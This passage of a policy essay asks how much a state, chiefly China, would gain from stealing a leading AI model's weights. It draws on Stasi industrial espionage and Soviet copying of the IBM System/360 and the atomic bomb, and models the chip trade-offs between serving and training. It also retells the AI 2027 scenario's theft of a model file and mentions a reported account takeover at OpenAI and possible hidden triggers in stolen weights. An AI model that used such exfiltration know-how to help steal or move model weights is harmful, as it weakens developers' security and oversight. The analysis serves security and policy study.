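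The index lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, with the date, source and a few keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched those they could to 16 industries. This placed 151,627 pieces in at least one industry, and about two-thirds of these concerned computers and electronics. They also calculated each industry's total factor productivity in East and West Germany, meaning the output that its capital and labour don't account for.

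They then tested whether an industry that received more stolen information, relative to its output, narrowed its gap with West Germany over the next three years. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries at once, the size of the existing gap and patent applications on both sides.

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that it already expected to fall behind or catch up, which would distort the result. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only the flow of information expected from informants already active in 1970. They made another using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans. In the working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) got larger effects from both methods than from the simple comparison, though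 the differences could be due to chance. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

#### How much it helped

According to the published paper, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent from spying. The estimate changed considerably between versions. The 2017 working paper implies a loss of only about 6 per cent without spying, and the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* says the productivity gap between the two countries would have been 9.5 per cent wider. All of them show a real gain for East Germany at a time when West Germany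 was nearly three times as productive.

Most of the gain came from a few pieces of information that the Stasi had rated very valuable. Stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in those industries were better able to use it. If that is right, a country that lets its own research decline will gain less from later thefts.

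#### What it did to East German research

There are no consistent figures for East German research spending by industry, so Glitz and Meyersson used patent applications as a stand-in. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents over the following three years. They estimate this effect in three ways in the published paper's online appendix. Patent applications fall in all three estimates, and the fall is statistically significant in two.

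In the simplest of these estimates, one more stolen piece per million euros of output goes with 0.144 fewer patent applications per million euros, compared with an industry average of 0.313. The flow to a typical industry varied by only about a quarter of a piece per million euros, and an increase of that size goes with roughly 12 per cent fewer patent applications than average.

The working paper also simulated an East Germany without spies. The productivity gap would have been about 8 per cent wider if patenting had stayed the same, and about 6 per cent wider if East German engineers had patented more to make up for the missing information. Spying therefore lost about a quarter of its benefit by displacing East Germany's own research. This fraction is uncertain because the estimated effect of patents on productivity is too imprecise to rule out zero.

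Patents are also an imperfect measure of research. An engineer who spends a year getting a stolen design to work may learn a lot and cost as much as before, but can't patent someone else's invention. Part of the fall in patents could therefore come from engineers doing different work, with no cut in spending. But the Stasi estimated that its spying had saved the economy about 75 million East German marks in research costs, a figure Glitz and Meyersson take from the historian Kristie Macrakis.

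Meyersson later called espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a way to lead, in remarks relayed by OODA Loop.

The Western embargo kept advanced machinery out of East Germany, and its population of 16 or 17 million limited its supply of engineers. Copying and original research both needed those engineers, which is probably why copying displaced research. China's scarce input would be chips, and serving a stolen model would use chips that could otherwise train its own. The effect could be similar, but we can't infer its size from the East German case. The Barcelona School of Economics summary says that spying has changed since the 1980s and that most economies today are not planned, but that the lessons fit centralised states such as China better than others.

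### Two Soviet copies

#### The IBM System/360

In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet factories were then making several kinds of computer that were mostly incompatible. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, a 1966 report by Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which was to lead work on a unified Soviet series, praised some features of IBM's system. A CIA study dates the final decision to follow IBM's design to about 1969, with work on some models already under way. Copying the design gave the Soviet bloc access to a large stock of existing programs. It also encouraged common standards for tapes, disks and data, according to the museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*.

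The copies did displace Soviet designs, mainly in civilian computing. The engineers in Minsk who had designed one of the country's most widely used computers switched to the IBM-compatible series, and so did their factory. But original designs for science and defence continued alongside the copies, according to *System software history in the USSR and in the world* (Prokhorov, 2026). Lebedev's institute developed some of the best known of these.

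Copying a computer took engineers and factories, which were scarce and which Soviet designs also needed. The Soviet designs that survived had customers who wanted something other than a copy and had the power to insist on it. A state that steals an AI model could similarly protect its own development by reserving chips for training before the agencies that want the stolen model can ask for them.

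Copying a computer was also slow, whereas a stolen AI model is usable as soon as someone gets it running. Soviet-bloc engineers had to design their own circuits and manufacture the parts, and they were testing the first prototypes in 1971, seven years after IBM's announcement.

#### The first atomic bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better bomb, but their leaders wanted a design they knew would work. The physicists kept developing their own design meanwhile and tested it in September 1951. It was lighter than the copy and considerably more powerful.

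In this case the stolen design displaced hardly any original work. In the 1940s the Soviet Union was most short of uranium and the plutonium made from it, and Fuchs' information couldn't supply either. The state still had to find ore, build reactors and extract the plutonium. But designing a better bomb took mostly physicists, explosives and calculation. The team working on the better design needed plutonium only when it was ready to test, so it could keep working while the copied bomb used up the first supply.

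AI developers can't separate the two so easily, because they need chips both to test ideas and to run finished models. If a stolen model takes up those chips, it delays development from the start. A state could imitate the Soviet arrangement only to the extent that its researchers can learn from small experiments or use chips that the stolen model doesn't need.

### "Software copies need no factory"

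One could object that these Cold War cases are the wrong comparison. A stolen computer design was useless without a factory, and a stolen bomb design was useless without a reactor. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a state that steals them shouldn't have to give anything up.

But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and R1 gives a rough idea of how soon this uses more chip time than the theft saved on training. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 would take one H100 about 116,000 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A company that used R1 instead of doing a similar training run would have saved roughly that much chip time. The same chip could generate about 1,350 tokens a second when running R1 at 10 per cent utilisation.

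| Use of R1 | H100s needed | Time until serving has used as much chip time as training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 specialists, 800,000 tokens a day each | 7 | 46 years |
| 700 million people, ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day each | 60,000 | 2 days |
| The same, with eight tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer | 540,000 | 5 hours |

If five companies had each avoided a training run like R1's, the chatbot in the second row would still have used up all the compute they saved in about ten days. Counting ten times as much compute for experiments would extend that to a little over three months. The objection therefore holds for a small group of specialists but not for a public service, which needs its data centre running for as long as people use the model.

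DeepSeek itself didn't have enough servers in February 2025, so it stopped selling new credit to the software developers who used its service, though anyone could still download its R1 model for free. Tencent's cloud customers faced the same shortage in 2026.

East Germany had a similar experience with hardware. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and Stasi agents had delivered the technology by September 1988. Copying had worked for a 1960s mainframe, but according to Macrakis, as relayed by OODA Loop, it stopped working when the country turned to advanced computing and memory chips.

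A data centre can change products more quickly than a computer factory can. The Minsk factory couldn't go back to Soviet designs without new tools, parts and software, whereas Tencent could put its own Hunyuan model on chips that had been running R1. If a state moves chips from training to a stolen model and regrets it, it can move them back within days. It would find it much harder to reassemble a team that knows how to train large models, and 01.AI's team had scattered within a few weeks.

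## Would theft close the gap with the leading country, and for how long?

A state that steals the leader's best model catches up as soon as its engineers get the model running. China would gain about six months, based on Lohn's estimate of the lag in April 2026, or perhaps nine. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the leader keeps working after the theft, and how fast the state falls behind again depends on what it does with the stolen model.

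### Three ways to use a stolen model

The state can serve the stolen model to its agencies, its companies and perhaps the public. It can use its chips to train a better model, starting from the stolen one. Or it can run many copies of the model to do AI research. A real state would probably do some of each, but the three uses are easier to compare separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 100,000 chips for developing models and is six months behind the leader. Without a theft it would stay six months behind, because it makes a month of progress every month, as the leader does. Its pace is proportional to its development compute raised to the power 0.4, so halving that compute cuts the pace to 0.5^0.4, or about 76 per cent, of what it was. In a year the state then makes about nine months of progress, nearly three fewer than it would have made with all its development compute.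 The stolen model puts the state six months ahead of where it would have been, and its later models build on the stolen one.

If the state serves the model widely, it moves 50,000 of its development chips to serving. If it trains a successor, it moves none, and it cancels a training run that would have kept 10,000 chips busy for a year. Adding those chips to the 90,000 used for other development work raises the pace of development by about 4 per cent for that year. If it runs AI researchers, they take up 15,000 chips. That alone would reduce the pace to 94 per cent of its previous level, but development still speeds up overall if the stolen model speeds up research by more than about 7 per cent compared with the state's own models.

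| Use of the stolen model | Pace | Gain left after one year | Gain left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving widely | 76% | 3.1 months | 0.2 months |
| Training the successor | 104% for a year, then 100% | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| AI researchers, 10% speed-up | 103% | 6.4 months | 6.7 months |
| AI researchers, 25% speed-up | 117% | 8.1 months | 10.1 months |

Serving the stolen model looks bad here because the table counts only progress in developing models. If the stolen model had 200 billion active weights, 50,000 chips could run about 125,000 agents for those two years. A government might well think the agents' work was worth more than the lead it gave up, particularly if they were finding flaws in other countries' software.

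Nobody has measured how much a thief could speed up its AI research by using stolen models as researchers. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI to do AI research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years. It also pointed out that a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model, so research done by AI could widen the gap even if each side's share of the chips stayed the same.

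### How long would the gain last?

The exponent of 0.4 is a guess. This table shows how long a six-month gain would last with other exponents, and if the state moved fewer of its development chips to serving.

| Exponent | A tenth moved | A quarter moved | Half moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 years | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.4 | 12 years | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.6 | 8 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
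| 0.8 | 6 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |

The longest times occur only because a state that moves a tenth of its development chips hardly slows down. The exponent on experiment compute could well be high. In the Cobb-Douglas model of AI research, with a fixed number of human researchers, it would be about 0.67 to 0.85. A state that halved its experiment compute would then lose the gain from theft in 13 to 16 months.

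The gain could disappear much sooner if the state can't build on the stolen model, perhaps because it lacks the training code or suspects a hidden trigger in the weights. Its own models would then still be six months behind the stolen one. At 76 per cent of its normal pace, the state would need about eight months to match it. By then it would be nearly two months behind where it would have been without the theft.

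A growing stock of chips makes the gain last longer, but only if the state limits how many chips go to serving. If serving always takes 50,000 chips, and the number available for development would otherwise grow by 70 per cent a year, about as fast as Huawei's output and smuggling might expand China's stock, the yearly loss shrinks. The total loss never exceeds about five months, so the state keeps part of the gain permanently. With growth of 39 per cent a year, the rate in IDC's forecast, the gain lasts about four years. If serving grows with the stock and always takes half, the gain lasts about two years, as before. Since demand for AI has been growing faster than the supply of chips, the state would probably have to ration the stolen model to make the gain last longer than two years.

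If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the state's grows by 70 per cent, the state's pace of development falls by about 14 per cent a year relative to the leader's, whether or not it steals anything. A state that also moved half its development compute to running models would be six months behind again after about a year and a half.

If a developer's pace of progress scales with its compute to the power of 0.4, one with a tenth of the leader's compute would advance at 40 per cent of the leader's pace and fall seven months further behind every year. Several Chinese developers have had a tenth or less, yet Epoch AI finds that the gap in capabilities hasn't changed much over time. This suggests either that compute matters less than the exponent implies or that copying makes up for much of the shortage. If copying kept them close, continued copying would also make the gain from a theft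 last longer.

### A scenario with one theft

The fullest published account of a stolen model is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might develop, with an invented American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on trend forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises.

In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, close to Zakaria's estimate of 14 per cent for the end of 2025. DeepCent is about six months behind. Beijing starts merging the country's AI companies, and soon nearly half of China's AI compute goes to a joint project led by DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of new chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China's real AI industry is much less organised than the one in the scenario.

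OpenBrain already uses a model called Agent-1 for AI research, which makes its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster. If China stole Agent-1, its own algorithms would speed up by nearly as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so China's overall progress would be about 25 per cent faster.

China waits for a better model. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves copy the 3-terabyte file in about 25 pieces from separate servers in under two hours. DeepCent then hurries to get the model running efficiently to speed up its own research.

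By August DeepCent has trained the stolen model further, but it is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. OpenBrain's newer models make its research 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 10 times at DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind in August and will have to train its own models from then on. In October it is still two months behind.

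The theft keeps DeepCent close to OpenBrain in time, but the difference between the two companies' models probably grows, because research in the scenario has become far faster. OpenBrain's earlier six-month lead, at Agent-1's speed, was worth nine months of progress at the normal speed. Its algorithms improve at 10 times the normal speed in June and 25 times in August, so a two-month lead is then worth between 20 and 50 months.

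Compute also matters more in the scenario than in the illustration. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses at half the pace, which would imply an exponent of 1 if nothing else differed. At that exponent, a state that moved half its development chips to serving would halve its pace and lose a six-month gain in a year. DeepCent also has older chips and a weaker model, so the exponent is probably somewhat lower.

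AI progress was at first slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that it had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then used a METR report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below half.

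If developers do train such a model soon, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe and might even get the weights. A state with only the recipe would still have to train the model while the leading country kept advancing. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of a training run's length. At the research speeds in *AI 2027*, that would be a very long delay, so the weights would be worth much more than the recipe.

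### One theft or several?

A state that expects to steal only once should put most of its development chips into training a successor, because nothing else will replace the stolen model when it goes out of date. If it expects to steal again, it can use more chips to run the stolen model and fewer to train its own, since the next theft will make up for the lost progress.

At the extreme, a state could stop developing models and steal the leader's best model once a year. It would be level with the leader just after each theft and a year behind just before the next, so on average it would be six months behind. China is about that far behind now, so a state in its position could keep roughly the same average gap while using all its development chips for serving.

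But the plan depends on thefts succeeding reliably. If each yearly attempt had an even chance of success, the state would be 18 months behind on average. If it instead kept half its development compute, and its pace stayed at 76 per cent, it would be only about four months behind on average.

A state with only one chance to steal a model must also decide when to use it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 but worry that OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They steal Agent-2 in February 2027 instead. Having Agent-1 for the roughly seven months before then would have given DeepCent about three and a half extra months of algorithmic progress. Each month with Agent-2 adds one and a half months more progress than a month with Agent-1 would, so the better model makes up for the delay in less than three months. This assumes that DeepCent gets as much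 out of each model as OpenBrain does, and that the break-in still works in February.

One of the scenario's authors later said that whether China should also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 had been a close decision. China was only two or three months behind, so it had less to gain from another theft, and OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make one harder and slower. In the story, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, after which copying Agent-3's 10-terabyte file would take more than three months, a rate of no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second.

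A researcher who commented on the draft thought a second theft was likely after all, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and thieves might be able to compress what they took. Shrinking the file to a tenth of its size would cut a three-month transfer to nine days.

Distillation is easier to repeat than a theft of weights, because a state can start again whenever a developer releases a new model. But it has to train a new student model each time, so a state that relies on repeated distillation needs to keep chips for training. A state that can repeatedly steal weights could move those chips to running the stolen models.

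### Do chip controls still matter after a theft?

American export controls are supposed to stop China from training the best models, but stolen weights contain the results of that training, so one could conclude that a single theft undoes the controls. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen automated researcher would erase the American lead just when developers needed that lead to give them time for safety work. As evidence of weak security, Harjas mentions that the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas would secure the companies before they go any further rather than drop the controls.

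Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that compute would still limit China, which needs chips for serving and experiments as well as training. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, China's use of foreign data centres, and distillation. Tighter controls would also make distillation itself harder, because doing it well takes a minimum amount of compute.

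According to one study that Anthropic cites, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened export controls. If the pace of progress scales with compute to the power of 0.4, a state with an eleventh of the leader's compute would advance at 38 per cent of the leader's pace, and a six-month gain from theft would last about ten months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so its forecast of the lead deserves some scepticism, but its point that serving models requires chips still holds.

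In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it implausible that American companies could keep a rival superpower out. They say that trying could take years and would drive away the Chinese researchers who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies. But they expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has to run AI, as well as on how capable the AI is. They therefore want the superpowers to compete in making chips instead of trying to be the only one with capable models. On this view, theft makes the number of chips more important, because both sides then have the same model.

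Some critics of the controls worry that a shortage pushes China to build its own chip industry and find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that Huawei is on course to produce 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from 4 per cent in 2026, and that efficient methods multiply what compute can do but can't replace it. Other critics would sell chips to anyone who can pay. Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject this position, report that its supporters think controls would concentrate power and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. If those supporters are right about defence, a stolen model would also be less dangerous.

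Both sides of the argument about theft have a point, because they have different uses in mind. Chip controls can do almost nothing to limit a hacking campaign with 10,000 agents, because it might need only 4,000 chips. They can do much more to limit a nationwide service or the training of a successor to the stolen model.

#### What would China do with an extra chip?

Suppose Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and companies used 77 per cent of them for serving, the share Corvino estimated for chips already in use. The other 138,000 would more than double the roughly 128,000 H100-equivalents that Corvino thinks China uses to develop models. If the speed of development rises with compute to the power of 0.4, development would go about a third faster, gaining four months a year. After a year and a half, the chips would have helped as much as a theft that gained six months.

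A stolen model could change how China divides its chips. With an elasticity of demand of 2, China might do best to use 91 per cent of them for running models. If it split the new chips that way, development would still gain nearly two months a year from them.

Chips that can't train large models can still help training by taking over serving work from better chips, which frees those chips to train. This helps only until the better chips have no serving work left to hand over, and heavy demand for a stolen model would delay that point. Washington therefore couldn't keep its exports from helping Chinese training by selling only chips meant for serving.

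### What if China is competing for reach?

All of this matters less if China is competing to get its models widely used, as Lohn thought, rather than to match the best American model. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States, which has bet on the most advanced models, could be losing ground to cheaper, open Chinese ones. Anthropic regards model capability as the most important part of the competition but accepts that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI faster at home and spreading it more widely abroad.

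A state that wanted its models used abroad could train small ones on text generated by a stolen model. Generating that text would take few chips. If the state published the small models' weights, foreign companies could run them on their own chips, and the state would gain users without using its own. Offering the stolen model itself abroad would be harder, because the original developer might recognise it.

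Running a service for foreign customers takes many more chips. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres offer cheap, second-tier models around the world, especially in poorer countries. China can spare the older chips for those data centres because it serves its home market partly with American chips it has bought, smuggled or rented. American chips sold to China would then help it extend its reach abroad, even if those chips stayed in China.

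Some Chinese developers now seem to want self-improving AI as well as reach. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Public remarks like these are weak evidence of what a company will do with its chips, and weaker evidence of what Beijing would do. But a government that also wanted self-improving AI would have good reason to give a stolen model to its AI researchers first and ration everyone else's access.
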